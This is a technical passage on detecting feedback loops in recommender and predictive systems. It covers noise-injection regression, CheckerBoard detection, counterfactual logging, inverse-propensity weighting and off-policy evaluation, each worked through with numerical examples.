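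A loop can also stop producing drift while it continues to affect people. To adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose 70% of listeners would finish a song if the app had no influence. The app places songs with higher predictions more prominently, so each percentage point of the prediction above 50% adds 0.2 points to the true rate. A model trained before launch predicts 70%, and after launch 74% of listeners finish the song. The retrained model predicts 74%, the rate rises to 74.8%, and within a few rounds the prediction and the rate both settle at about 75%. Retraining then no longer changes the model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. The model is perfectly calibrated, and a drift detector finds no drift.

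Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, note that the data at a stable point do not refute the model, and compare these points to echo chambers. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of retraining a model, which is near zero at a stable point, from the effect of having deployed it at all. In the song example, retraining has no effect and deployment has an effect of five points.

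The stable model doesn't have the lowest error. If the app predicted 83%, the true rate would be about 77%, and the mean squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183. The error would fall because outcomes are easier to predict when the rate is further from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing outcomes steering, as opposed to learning. A fall in error after deployment may therefore mean the model has made people more predictable.

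Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, uses a simple model of financial forecasting to prove that the strength of feedback cannot be estimated from passive records. In the model, the next outcome is Y = μ(H) + βA + ε, where H is the history, A is the action taken on the forecast, β is the strength of feedback and ε is noise. If nobody acted on the forecasts during the period recorded, A is always zero, so every value of β fits the records equally well, however many there are. Schmitt also proves that randomised actions identify β, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

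### Regressing tomorrow's prediction on today's noise

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) illustrates the problem with a classifier that estimates whether a search query has commercial intent. One of its inputs is the expected cost of an ad click. The team that serves the ads starts fetching more candidate ads for queries with high scores. More ads then compete in the auction, click costs rise, and the higher costs raise the classifier's scores further. Neither team has done anything unreasonable, and the classifier's owners may not know that the other team uses their scores.

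If engineers knew every path that feedback could take, they could switch off each one and watch what happens. The method of Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, doesn't require that knowledge. Let ŷ_t be today's prediction for a case, and let ŷ_{t+1}[y] be tomorrow's prediction if the system publishes y today. The symbol ∅ means that the system never published any predictions. Feedback is the difference

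feedback = ŷ_{t+1}[ŷ_t] − ŷ_{t+1}[∅]

Nobody can observe both terms for the same case, so the definition compares potential outcomes, like the effect of a drug on a patient who either takes it or doesn't. Switching the predictor off for some cases would reveal the second term, but it may be unclear how a large system should behave without the predictor.

In the simplest version, feedback is proportional to the published prediction, so ŷ_{t+1}[y] = ŷ_{t+1}[∅] + βy. The team draws a random number ν for each case, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero, and publishes ŷ_t + ν instead of ŷ_t. Tomorrow's prediction is then

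ŷ_{t+1}[ŷ_t + ν] = ŷ_{t+1}[∅] + βŷ_t + βν

The first two terms on the right are unrelated to ν because ν is pure noise. A regression of tomorrow's prediction on ν therefore recovers β:

β̂ = Cov(ŷ_{t+1}, ν) / Var(ν)

If β is zero, tomorrow's predictions are the same on average for cases with high and low noise. Seasons, trends and changes in taste make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because they affect both kinds of case equally.

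Every team that uses the predictions has to receive the noisy version. Chamandy and colleagues recommend adding the noise secretly and never giving other teams the raw predictions. If the ads team could still read the raw predictions, the feedback it caused would not depend on ν, and the regression would miss it.

### How many cases the test needs

The standard error of the slope is approximately

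SE(β̂) ≈ (spread of tomorrow's predictions) / (spread of the noise × √n)

where "spread" means standard deviation and n is the number of cases. With 50,000 songs, noise of 0.1 and predictions with a spread of 2, the standard error is 2 / (0.1 × 224), or about 0.09. A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a slope 2.8 times its standard error, which here is 0.25.

Most of the spread of 2 comes from differences between songs that the team can predict from today's scores. Wager and colleagues therefore subtract the expected value of tomorrow's prediction given today's raw prediction, and regress only the remainder on ν. In the music app, where the correlation is 0.97, this reduces the spread from 2 to about 0.5. The standard error falls to 0.02, and the smallest slope that the test would usually detect falls from 0.25 to 0.06. Without this step, the team would need 16 times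 as many songs for the same precision. Doubling the noise would halve the standard error, but it would harm users more.

A slope of 0.06 means that raising a song's score by 1 today raises it by 0.06 tomorrow. If feedback works the same way every day and depends only on the previous day's prediction, a score that would have been b without feedback settles at b/(1 − β), where β is the slope. This is about 6% further from zero for a slope of 0.06 and a third further for a slope of 0.25. With a slope of 1 or more, scores would grow without limit. The test can therefore detect loops much too weak to cause such growth, as long as they act between one prediction and the next. If the effect appears within a day, the test could detect it after a single day, which may be long before clicks or sales change.

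Even a large slope shows only that predictions affect later predictions, not that the effect is harmful.

### Feedback that starts at a threshold

Many systems act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. For example, a site might promote every result with a score above zero. A linear function describes this kind of feedback poorly, so Wager and colleagues replace βy with a general feedback function f(y). Adding noise ν to today's prediction ŷ_t then changes tomorrow's prediction by f(ŷ_t + ν) − f(ŷ_t).

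The team can't observe this difference for any one case, but it can estimate f in two steps. First it fits a smooth curve, m(y), for the average of tomorrow's predictions among cases with a raw prediction of y today. This curve includes ordinary trends as well as average feedback. It then fits f by least squares in the equation

ŷ_{t+1} − m(ŷ_t) = f(ŷ_t + ν) − f̄(ŷ_t) + error

where f̄(y) is the average of f(y + ν) over all the noise values that the team might have drawn. Subtracting the two averages removes everything that today's raw prediction could explain, and what remains depends on the noise that each case happened to get. In practice, f is a spline, a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces, plus a jump wherever the team expects one.

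Feedback can be much easier to detect if we know where to expect a jump. Suppose the app promotes songs with scores above zero, which adds 0.5 to their scores the next day. Scores average −4 with a spread of 2, so only about 2% of songs qualify. The straight-line test would find an average slope of about 0.013, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.02. But noise of 0.1 is enough to move songs close to zero across the threshold, and about 270 of the 50,000 songs are within 0.1 of it. A test for a jump at zero uses these songs to estimate the size of the jump with a standard error of about 0.06, so the jump of 0.5 would be almost nine standard errors from zero.

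The method can't recover the overall level of f, because it compares only cases with different noise. Feedback that added 0.3 to every song, whatever its score, would not show up. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero, which they describe as a rather arbitrary choice.

### The pilot study

Wager and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression classifier running in a search engine. The engineers were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this could create harmful loops. The researchers took about 100,000 data points from real log files, fit the model on half of them, and used the other half to simulate feedback over five time periods, with noise of 0.1 in log-odds at each step.

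The researchers added the feedback themselves, using about six rules that raised some of the model's inputs by random amounts if those inputs were already high and the published prediction was above zero. They deliberately chose rules that broke the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction, which made the test harder. The estimated curve fitted imperfectly but had roughly the right shape, including the jump at zero. Six further simulations used artificial data, with 100,000 pairs of predictions and noise of 0.25. In these, the method recovered the feedback function accurately, and it correctly found no feedback in the one simulation that had none.

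The pilot shows that the method can recover a known loop from realistic data. The feedback existed only in the simulation, so the pilot couldn't test whether noise reaches all the users of a prediction in a working system or whether the effect appears by the next period.

### What the regression misses when the model retrains

Wager and colleagues assume that today's prediction can change tomorrow's inputs, such as a song's click rate, but not the model that turns those inputs into predictions. This assumption suits the query classifier, which Google's statisticians would rarely retrain because retraining requires hand-labelled data. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, the test is designed to detect feature loops and can miss ML model loops such as the two-song trap.

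Retraining spreads the effect of one case's noise to other cases through the parameters they share. In the song-finishing example, suppose the model uses the average behaviour of 50,000 listeners to make the same prediction for all of them. Adding a point to one listener's prediction makes that listener 0.2 points more likely to finish the song. This raises the average, and therefore the next model's prediction for everyone, by 0.2/50,000 = 0.000004 points. A case-by-case regression of next predictions on noise would find a slope of 0.000004, which is effectively zero, even though raising everyone's prediction by a point would raise the next model's predictions by 0.2 points.

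The team could find this loop by regressing each listener's behavior on the noise, instead of regressing the next prediction on it. The slope would be 0.2. This works if each listener responds only to their own prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this condition as a kind of locality, meaning that changing the model's output for other people doesn't affect this person's outcome. The condition would fail if listeners influenced each other, or if promoting one song left less room for another.

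Another approach is to perturb the model itself. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) compares data collected under the current model with data collected under a slightly altered one, and uses the difference to estimate how changes in the model's parameters affect the data. In its experiment with mild feedback, each estimate required 20,000 observations from each version. The experiment with strong feedback used a smaller alteration and 100,000 observations from each version. A team would need separate experiments on whole retrained systems to follow the effect through several rounds of retraining.

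Noise can also be too small to change any decision. In the two-song app, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points would practically never lift B's estimate of 9% above A's 10%. The app would keep playing A, every slope would be zero, and the test would pass a system that has permanently stopped playing its better song. With noise of one percentage point, B would win about a quarter of the showings, and the app would soon correct its estimate of B's click rate. Noise that large would act as exploration traffic, repairing the loop as well as testing for it.

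### CheckerBoard detection

Gower-Winter and colleagues look for a different effect, in which predictions change the kind of cases that arrive later. For example, if a bank approves loans for one kind of applicant, more people of that kind may apply. Their method, CheckerBoard detection, replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and has three stages.

In the first stage, the method divides the range of one input into bands and assigns them alternating predictions of 0 and 1, regardless of what the model would have predicted. After a set number of cases, called the trial length, it swaps the predictions, so a band that received 1 now receives 0. The pattern looks like a checkerboard when plotted against time. Because each band gets both predictions, a lasting difference between the bands can't explain the result.

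In the second stage, the method compares the first and last 100 cases of each trial. For each class, it measures how the shares of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases changed during the trial. If a correct prediction leads to more cases like it, the correctly predicted share should grow and the incorrectly predicted share should shrink.

The third stage compares the two sets of changes with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the values and checks whether one set tends to rank higher than the other. The method reports performative drift if the p-value is below 0.01.

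To test the method, the researchers wrote a simulator that draws cases from weighted clusters. A cluster's weight determines how often it supplies a case. After a correct prediction, the simulator raises or lowers the weight of the case's cluster by an amount the paper calls the drift strength. The researchers did 50 runs of 100,000 cases at each setting. The table gives the share of runs with an alarm for a trial length of 1,000 cases.

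| Drift strength | Correct predictions attract similar cases, one class only | Correct predictions deter similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 94% |

Longer trials improved detection at every strength, because the loop had more time to build up. But even with trials of 2,500 cases, detection declined at strengths below 0.001.

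Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that these strengths are hard to relate to a real system. In the simulations where correct predictions deter similar cases, the clusters start with a total weight of about 10. A trial of 1,000 cases includes about 500 correct predictions, which remove roughly 5% of the total weight at a strength of 0.001 and roughly half at 0.01. The method was therefore reliable when one trial greatly changed the mix of cases, but no better than chance when it changed the mix by a few per cent. The method may waste information, since with 1,000-case trials it ignores the middle 800 cases.

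False alarms are a more serious problem. Across all the experiments, the method reported drift in 0–20% of runs that had none. The test's nominal false-alarm rate was 1%, so testing two classes should produce a false alarm in at most 2% of runs. One possible reason for the excess is that the two sets of changes come from the same windows and tend to move in opposite directions, whereas the Mann-Whitney test assumes they are independent. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider the observed rates promising, and note that the alarm often came from only one class. But if one system in ten had a loop and the method caught every one, a 20% false-alarm rate would still make nearly two-thirds of the alarms false.

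The method seems able to distinguish performative from intrinsic drift. It rarely raised an alarm when the researchers abruptly moved all the clusters, or let them move slowly, unless there was also a loop. Detection fell sharply when abrupt changes came more often than once per trial. The method could still make errors under slow drift, for example if a group of cases moved from one band to the next during a trial.

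In the tests so far, the checkerboard made every prediction. The method quickly lost power when the real model handled some of the traffic. With a simple threshold model, the detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when the model handled a quarter of the traffic, and to 4% when it handled half. Narrower bands raised the rate to 100% at a quarter of the traffic, but only to 12% at half. With a model that made random predictions, the method still worked well when the model handled up to three-quarters of the traffic.

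The threshold model was harder to work around because it created its own loop, and the mix of cases soon stopped changing. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the method must detect drift before that happens. The method therefore suits new systems, and would probably miss a loop in a recommender that has been running for years. Wager and colleagues' regression can still detect such a loop, because the effect of today's score on tomorrow's remains measurable after the scores have settled.

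No existing dataset had a known loop, so the researchers also added simulated loops to three real datasets. On water quality and loan data, the method detected nearly all the loops except at the lowest strength. On credit card data, where 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, it detected none. This is discouraging for recommenders, where clicks may be almost as rare.

### What the noise costs

Noise of 0.1 in log-odds usually changes a predicted click rate of 10% to something between 9.1% and 10.9%. This affects users only if it changes which items they see, and then mostly by swapping items with nearly equal scores. Noise is riskier when a system applies a strict threshold, because a small change can reverse an important decision, such as whether to grant a loan. If limiting the largest change is the priority, Wager and colleagues suggest randomly adding or subtracting a fixed amount rather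 than drawing from a normal distribution, which occasionally produces large values.

The loss of accuracy from adding noise is easier to justify in a short test than permanently. Wager and colleagues consider using the estimated slope to subtract feedback from later predictions. Ignoring feedback adds β² × E[ŷ²] to the squared error, where β is the slope and E[ŷ²] is the average squared prediction. Correcting for it adds Var(β̂) × E[ŷ²], from uncertainty in the estimated slope, plus the variance of the noise. With 50,000 songs, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and predictions centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, the correction adds about 0.012. Ignoring feedback adds 0.04 if the slope is 0.1, but only 0.0016 if it is 0.02. The correction is worthwhile when the slope is larger than about 0.055.

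Chamandy and colleagues simulated such a correction over 52 weeks, with 100,000 predictions a week and a feedback slope of 0.3. With noise of 0.1, errors in the first weeks were about as large as with no correction, then fell quickly but erratically. Noise of 0.7 seemed about right. With noise of 1.3, the steadier estimates later on didn't make up for the poor early predictions. The random variation in the true outcome had a standard deviation of 1, so noise of 0.7 was easily perceptible.

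CheckerBoard detection causes many more wrong predictions because it ignores the model entirely. If the two classes are equally common, about half of its forced predictions are wrong, or 50,000 in a test of 100,000 cases. That might be tolerable for choosing between two songs, but not for fraud checks or medical treatment. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that other methods would be necessary where deliberate errors are infeasible or unethical.

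### Testing before deployment, and on live systems

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) moves the test earlier, to when a team is still collecting training data. The team assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, then uses a chi-squared test to compare the two groups' outcomes. The test doesn't need a trained model, so the rest of the loop can't have distorted the data yet. It measures only whether predictions affect outcomes, the link that the case-by-case regression misses when a model retrains.

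If the outcome occurs at rate a in one group and b in the other, they estimate the minimum size of each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

For rates of 10% and 12%, this gives about 1,900 cases per group. With that many cases, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about 3,800 cases per group. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples both figures. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with a given budget "regions of indistinguishability", and a negative result doesn't rule out feedback that small. The test can also miss effects that go in opposite directions for different kinds of people, because it compares only the overall averages.

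They then applied the test to real records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had randomised where some recommended items appeared on the page. They treated the left and right positions as the two "predictions" and clicks as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect on clicks for men's clothing (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. This is randomised evidence that the display affects clicks, but the study didn't check whether those clicks changed a retrained model's predictions, which a feedback loop would also require.

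Display effects can be much larger elsewhere. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, an increase of 21%. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (*An engine not a camera*, 2024) experimented on live search results without the search company's help. Their browser extension randomly rearranged participants' results, and they analysed tens of thousands of clicks to measure how much the arrangement influences people's choices. Outsiders can randomise what people see this way, but they can't observe whether the search engine's later predictions change in response.

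None of these studies detected a naturally occurring feedback loop by adding noise to a live system's predictions. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that CheckerBoard detection has not yet been tested in practice, and Wager and colleagues simulated the feedback in their pilot. Companies may run such tests without publishing them.

*Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a case where the test could be useful. The paper's model decides when to trigger shopping content and may rely heavily on a user's recent shopping activity, which its own decisions can influence. The team identifies this as a possible feedback loop but leaves its analysis to future work. During the experiments, the model triggered shopping content slightly less often from month to month, while engagement did not change significantly. A feedback loop, seasonal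 effects or a change in users' interests could explain the decline. Adding noise to the triggering score would show whether today's decisions affect a user's later scores, but not whether seeing less shopping content is worse for that user.

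## Logging what else could have been shown

Counterfactual logging means recording what else the system could have shown, how likely it was to show each option, and the outcome. A team needs this information to estimate how people would have responded to a different choice. Adding noise to predictions shows only whether they affect later data.

An item's propensity is the probability that the logging policy shows it in a given situation. In the two-song app with 5% exploration traffic, song A's propensity is 97.5% and song B's is 2.5%.

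### What each record needs

Netflix chooses one title for its "billboard", a banner on the homepage. Kawale and Chow, in *A Multi-Armed Bandit Framework for Recommendations at Netflix*, list what the system stores when it makes this choice: the candidate titles, the data it had about them, the exploration probability, the model's version and weights, and the selected title. When the member later sees or plays a title, that event is logged with the same page identifier as the choice, so engineers can match each outcome to the decision behind it.

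| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Distinguishing items that people ignored from items that the system never considered |
| Propensities | Estimating what another policy would have achieved |
| Context and features | Working out what another model would have chosen in the same situation |
| Position | Separating an item's appeal from the advantage of a prominent place |
| Model version | Keeping records apart when a new release changes the propensities |
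| Outcome, including no response | Measuring success for every item shown |

The logged features must be the values the model used at the time. If engineers look up a song's play count a week later, it will include plays that the recommendation caused. The propensity of the item shown is enough to evaluate another policy, but some diagnostics below need the propensities of all candidates.

Fields missing from a log limit later analysis. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) released a log from the video platform Kuaishou, which had inserted random videos into ordinary feeds. The paper withheld the insertion probability for commercial reasons. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) audited this log and found that it also omits each video's position in the list and the identity of the video it replaced, so no analysis of the log can account for position.

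### Reweighting the log

Suppose the two-song app logs 10,000 showings. A has 975 clicks from 9,750 showings, and B has 30 clicks from 250. The overall click rate is 10.05%. What would it have been if the app had chosen each song half the time?

An even policy would have shown each song with probability 0.5. Each record of A should therefore count 0.5/0.975 = 0.51 times, and each record of B should count 0.5/0.025 = 20 times. A's clicks then add up to 500 and B's to 600, a total of 1,100 in 10,000 showings. The estimated click rate is 11%, which is correct because it is the average of the true rates, 10% and 12%.

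This is inverse-propensity weighting. Let π₀(a | x) be the probability that the logging policy showed item a in context x, and let π(a | x) be the probability under the policy that the team wants to evaluate. Record i has the importance weight

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

and if rᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the estimated click rate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ

The estimate is right on average because the propensities cancel. The log contains item a with probability π₀(a | x), and multiplying this by the weight π(a | x)/π₀(a | x) leaves π(a | x), which is how often the new policy would have shown the item. This works only if π₀ is above zero for every item the new policy might show.

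*Recommendations as treatments* (Joachims, London and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) used it to evaluate changes to advertising on Microsoft's Bing search engine. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recommender systems, treating each recommendation like a drug that a doctor gives to only some patients.

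Luck can upset the estimate even when the propensities are correct. Suppose B happened to get 280 showings and 34 clicks, and A got 9,720 showings and 972 clicks. Inverse-propensity weighting now gives 11.8%. B's click rate is close to its true value, but B has more records than expected, and each counts 20 times. The weights add up to about 10,600, although there are only 10,000 records. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of n:

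V̂ₛₙ = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This gives 11.1%. Schnabel and colleagues note that self-normalising adds a small bias but often reduces the variance.

Self-normalising can also hide the fact that the log has no data on an option. Suppose the app never plays B, and A gets 1,000 clicks in 10,000 showings. Each record has a weight of 0.5, so the ordinary estimate for the even policy is 5%, which is suspiciously low. The self-normalised estimate is 10%, which looks reasonable but comes entirely from A. Bottou and colleagues warn that normalising gives wrong results when the log has too little data on some options.

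Bottou and colleagues instead report how much the log leaves unknown. The even policy would show B half the time, and B's click rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the even policy's click rate lies between 5% and 55%. More records of A would not narrow this range. They calculate the range separately from the uncertainty due to a limited sample, so a team can tell whether it needs more data of the same kind or more exploration.

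### Recorded and estimated propensities

Many logs don't record propensities, so analysts must estimate them. Schnabel and colleagues show that an error in a propensity multiplies that item's expected contribution by the true propensity divided by the estimated one. If an analyst estimates B's propensity at 5% when it was 2.5%, B's clicks count half as much as they should, and the estimate for the even policy falls from 11% to about 8%.

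Analysts often infer exposure from popularity as a shortcut. Suppose an analyst has only the clicks, 975 for A and 30 for B, and uses each song's share of them as its propensity. Dividing a song's clicks by that share gives the same number for every song, so every policy has an estimated click rate of 10.05%. The correction removes the difference in the songs' appeal along with the difference in their exposure. In practice, analysts use less extreme versions, but they still have to separate exposure from appeal using data that mix the two.

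A feedback loop makes propensities harder to estimate. *DPR* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) models the chance of an interaction as an item's relevance multiplied by its exposure, where exposure in each round depends on relevance and on exposure in the previous round. It concludes that raw interaction counts are a poor basis for propensities because they don't account for how exposure changes as the loop runs. Its method still uses those counts, but raises them to a power that represents the loop's influence.

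In one of Schnabel and colleagues' simulations, however, estimated propensities gave more accurate results than the true ones. The lucky draw above suggests why. B's recorded propensity was 2.5%, but B got 2.8% of the showings. Using 2.8% as the propensity corrects for the extra showings and reduces the estimate from 11.8% to 11.1%. With two songs, this only requires counting showings. It is much harder when propensities differ for every listener and the log contains only one showing in each situation.

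### Ten songs and a narrowing policy

A team can also use the importance weights to monitor the live system. Suppose an app chooses among ten songs, and the team compares it with a uniform policy that shows each song 10% of the time. The app initially matches that policy, then starts showing one favourite 55% of the time and each of the other songs 5%. Later, it shows the favourite 91% of the time and each of the others 1%.

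The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision as the reweighted log:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If every song has some chance of selection, the effective sample size is on average about n / Σ π(a)²/π₀(a). At the second stage, the sum is 0.01/0.55 + 9 × 0.01/0.05 = 1.82, so the effective sample size is 55% of the log. At the third stage, it is 11%.

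| Measure | 10% each | 55%, others 5% | 91%, others 1% | 100%, others 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 100% | 55% | 11% | 100% |
| Mean importance weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of songs with support | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Effective number of songs, from propensity entropy | 10 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Requests needed to show a given minor song 1,900 times | 19,000 | 38,000 | 190,000 | No number is enough |

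In the last column, the app shows only the favourite, so every record has the same weight and the effective sample size returns to 100%. But support, the set of items that the logging policy had some chance of showing, has fallen to one song, and the mean weight has fallen to 0.1. A team that tracked only the effective sample size would wrongly think the log had recovered.

The mean weight should be close to 1 if the propensities are correct and the log supports everything the comparison policy would show. A lower value can mean missing support or wrong propensities. In the earlier example, where the analyst overestimated B's propensity, the mean weight is 0.76. This check is easy to run because it doesn't use the outcomes.

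If all ten songs have a true click rate of 10%, the dashboard shows 10% in every column, but learning slows. Once the team knows the favourite's click rate is 10%, it needs to show another song about 1,900 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a click rate of 12%. With 10,000 requests a day, that takes about two days under the uniform policy and 19 days at the third stage.

This warning can come early because the team can calculate the effective sample size from the policy's probabilities, before listeners respond. The effective sample size drops on the day a new model starts concentrating its choices, while any loss of clicks may take much longer to appear.

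But a low reading means only that the log has become less useful for learning about other choices. The app may have learned from plenty of data that the favourite is the best song, or an engineer may have reduced the exploration share to protect the user experience. Neither would make the loop degenerate, yet the weights would be the same if the app had settled on the wrong song by accident.

The effective sample size also depends on the comparison policy. It is always 100% when the live policy is compared with itself, and it will be tiny for almost any useful recommender when the comparison is a uniform choice from millions of items. To follow a trend, a team has to keep the comparison policy fixed, for example as a uniform choice among the candidates or as last quarter's model.

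These diagnostics can detect narrowing that exposure counts miss, because the weights measure how predictable each decision is, whereas exposure counts measure whether those decisions favour the same items. Suppose an app has ten songs and ten equally large groups of listeners. It shows each group a different favourite 91% of the time and each of the other nine songs 1% of the time. Every song gets 10% of total exposure, so the Gini coefficient is 0, but the effective sample size is only 11%. If every group had the same favourite, the effective sample size would still be 11%, but the Gini coefficient would be 0.81.

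Reserving a share of traffic for exploration limits how far the effective sample size can fall. The app would produce the 55% and 91% stages if it chose uniformly among all ten songs for 50% and 10% of its traffic, respectively, and showed the favourite the rest of the time. If the exploration share is ε, the effective sample size against a uniform policy can't fall much below ε, apart from sampling noise. Once the remaining traffic becomes predictable, the effective sample size will settle near that minimum and be of little use for detecting further changes.

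### Comparing ordinary and exploration traffic

The diagnostics so far don't show whether the model is wrong about items it rarely or never shows. A team can check by comparing the model's accuracy on ordinary and exploration traffic. Once the two-song model has settled on A, it correctly predicts A's click rate of 10% but still predicts 9% for B. On exploration traffic, which is split evenly between the songs, the average prediction is 9.5% but the click rate is 11%.

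The gap of 1.5 points comes from the error on B. With only 500 exploration showings, the click rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the team couldn't yet be confident the gap was real. With 5,000 showings, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

Random recommendations should do worse than personalised ones, so a gap in raw click rates is no cause for alarm. In the Kuaishou log, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary and random showings for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of a video in ordinary showings and 13% in random ones, with a video watched more than once counted as 100%. Much of this gap may be because Kuaishou is good at matching videos to people.

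Zhang and colleagues ranked 38 video categories by average watch time relative to video length, once using the ordinary log and once using the random log. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.78, and seven of the top ten categories were the same. For clicks, the correlation was only 0.44. A team deciding which categories to promote would therefore make some different choices if it used the ordinary log instead of the random one, especially if it went by clicks. These comparisons don't settle which categories are intrinsically better, because videos within a category got different amounts of exposure in the two logs.

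A team can also follow the gap over time. Between the first nine days of the experiment and the next eight, the average gap per category went from 0.178 to 0.173, a difference well within the margin of error. Seventeen days may be too short for a loop to have any visible effect. Because the gap was stable, though, the researchers could use each category's gap from the first period to correct the ordinary figures in the second. This reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025 without using the second period's random data. A single correction for all categories left an error of 0.053.

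Netflix's exploration data are also useful for testing new models. Kawale and Chow describe a method called replay, which uses records where the system chose a title uniformly at random. The analyst keeps only the records where the new model would have chosen the same title. The share of kept records with a play estimates how well the new model would do. Replay is the simplest form of self-normalised weighting. It needs a lot of data, because with 50 candidates the analyst keeps only about one record in 50.

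### How far random data change model rankings

Researchers outside companies rely on a few public datasets with randomised exposure.

| Dataset | Random data | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 54,000 ratings of 1,000 songs by 5,400 users | 311,704 ratings by 15,400 users |
| Coat | 4,640 ratings of 300 coats by 290 people | 6,960 ratings by the same people |
| Open Bandit | 2.7 million showings of 80 fashion products | 24 million showings of the same products |
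| KuaiRand | 1.2 million showings of 7,583 videos to 27,285 users | 322 million showings of 32 million videos to the same users |

Yahoo! R3 and Coat are small datasets in which researchers asked people to rate randomly chosen items, rather than recording a live system's random choices. The Coat participants were paid crowd workers in a simulated shop. KuaiRand is closer to normal use because people didn't know that some videos were chosen at random. However, Gao and colleagues kept only users who had seen at least ten of these videos, about 27,000 of more than 200,000, so heavy users are probably overrepresented.

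*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) trained 104 models on the ordinary ratings of songs in Yahoo! R3 and coats in Coat, then ranked them on held-out ordinary ratings and again on ratings of randomly chosen items. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.62 for Yahoo! R3 and 0.20 for Coat. If there are no ties, the two tests agreed on which model was better in 81% of pairs for Yahoo! R3 and 60% for Coat, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

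A handful of popular items caused much of the disagreement. Five of Yahoo's 1,000 songs supplied 8% of the ordinary test ratings. A model called BPR scored far higher than a matrix factorisation model on those five songs (0.62 to 0.33), but slightly lower on the other 995 (0.22 to 0.25). Overall, BPR scored slightly higher on the ordinary test and slightly lower on the random data. Leaving out the five most popular coats raised the agreement for Coat from 0.20 to 0.51.

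Weighting the ordinary test by estimated propensities raised τ only to 0.64 for songs and 0.23 for coats, and neither gain was statistically significant. But these propensities were inferred from item popularity and assumed to be the same for every user, so the result is evidence against this crude estimate and doesn't show whether recorded propensities would help. Dividing the items into popular and less popular groups and averaging the results worked better, with a τ of 0.71 for songs and 0.28 for coats.

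The low agreement has other causes. Many of the 104 models were versions of the same algorithm in different sizes, which are hard to rank reliably on any data. Parajuli and colleagues cite earlier findings that changing how researchers divide the data into training and test sets can substantially change how models rank.

Schnabel and colleagues had more success using estimated propensities in training. Weighting reduced a matrix factorisation model's mean squared error on the random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99 for Yahoo! R3 and from 1.20 to 1.09 for Coat. They estimated the propensities using 5% of the random ratings for Yahoo! R3 and only characteristics of the people and coats for Coat. The larger gain on Yahoo! R3 may be partly due to that random sample, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

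Newer methods still rely on these benchmarks. *ConAlign* (2026), which tries to balance accuracy on biased and unbiased data, uses Coat, Yahoo! R3 and a reduced version of KuaiRand. A good result on 300 coats or a few thousand videos is weak evidence that a method will work on a catalogue of millions.

### How well the estimates match live results

An off-policy estimate uses one policy's log to estimate how a new policy would perform. The most convincing test is to run the new policy and compare its actual performance with the estimate.

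On Bing, an ad needs a minimum score to appear in the main column of search results. Bottou and colleagues multiplied this minimum by a random number for each page, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. They used 22 million pages collected over five weeks to estimate what would have happened with different minimums. Their estimates for the number of ads, clicks and revenue closely matched the results from a separate share of the traffic, where the minimums were about 18% lower. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

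This case was favourable because the team was changing only one number, and the 18% cut was well inside the range that the random multipliers had covered. The uncertainty due to missing exploration grew sharply outside that range.

*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides a harder test, with data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN. For a week, the site randomly assigned each request either to a uniform policy or to Thompson sampling, which favours products that seem to attract clicks. Researchers can therefore estimate the uniform policy's click rate from the Thompson sampling log and compare the estimate with the observed rate.

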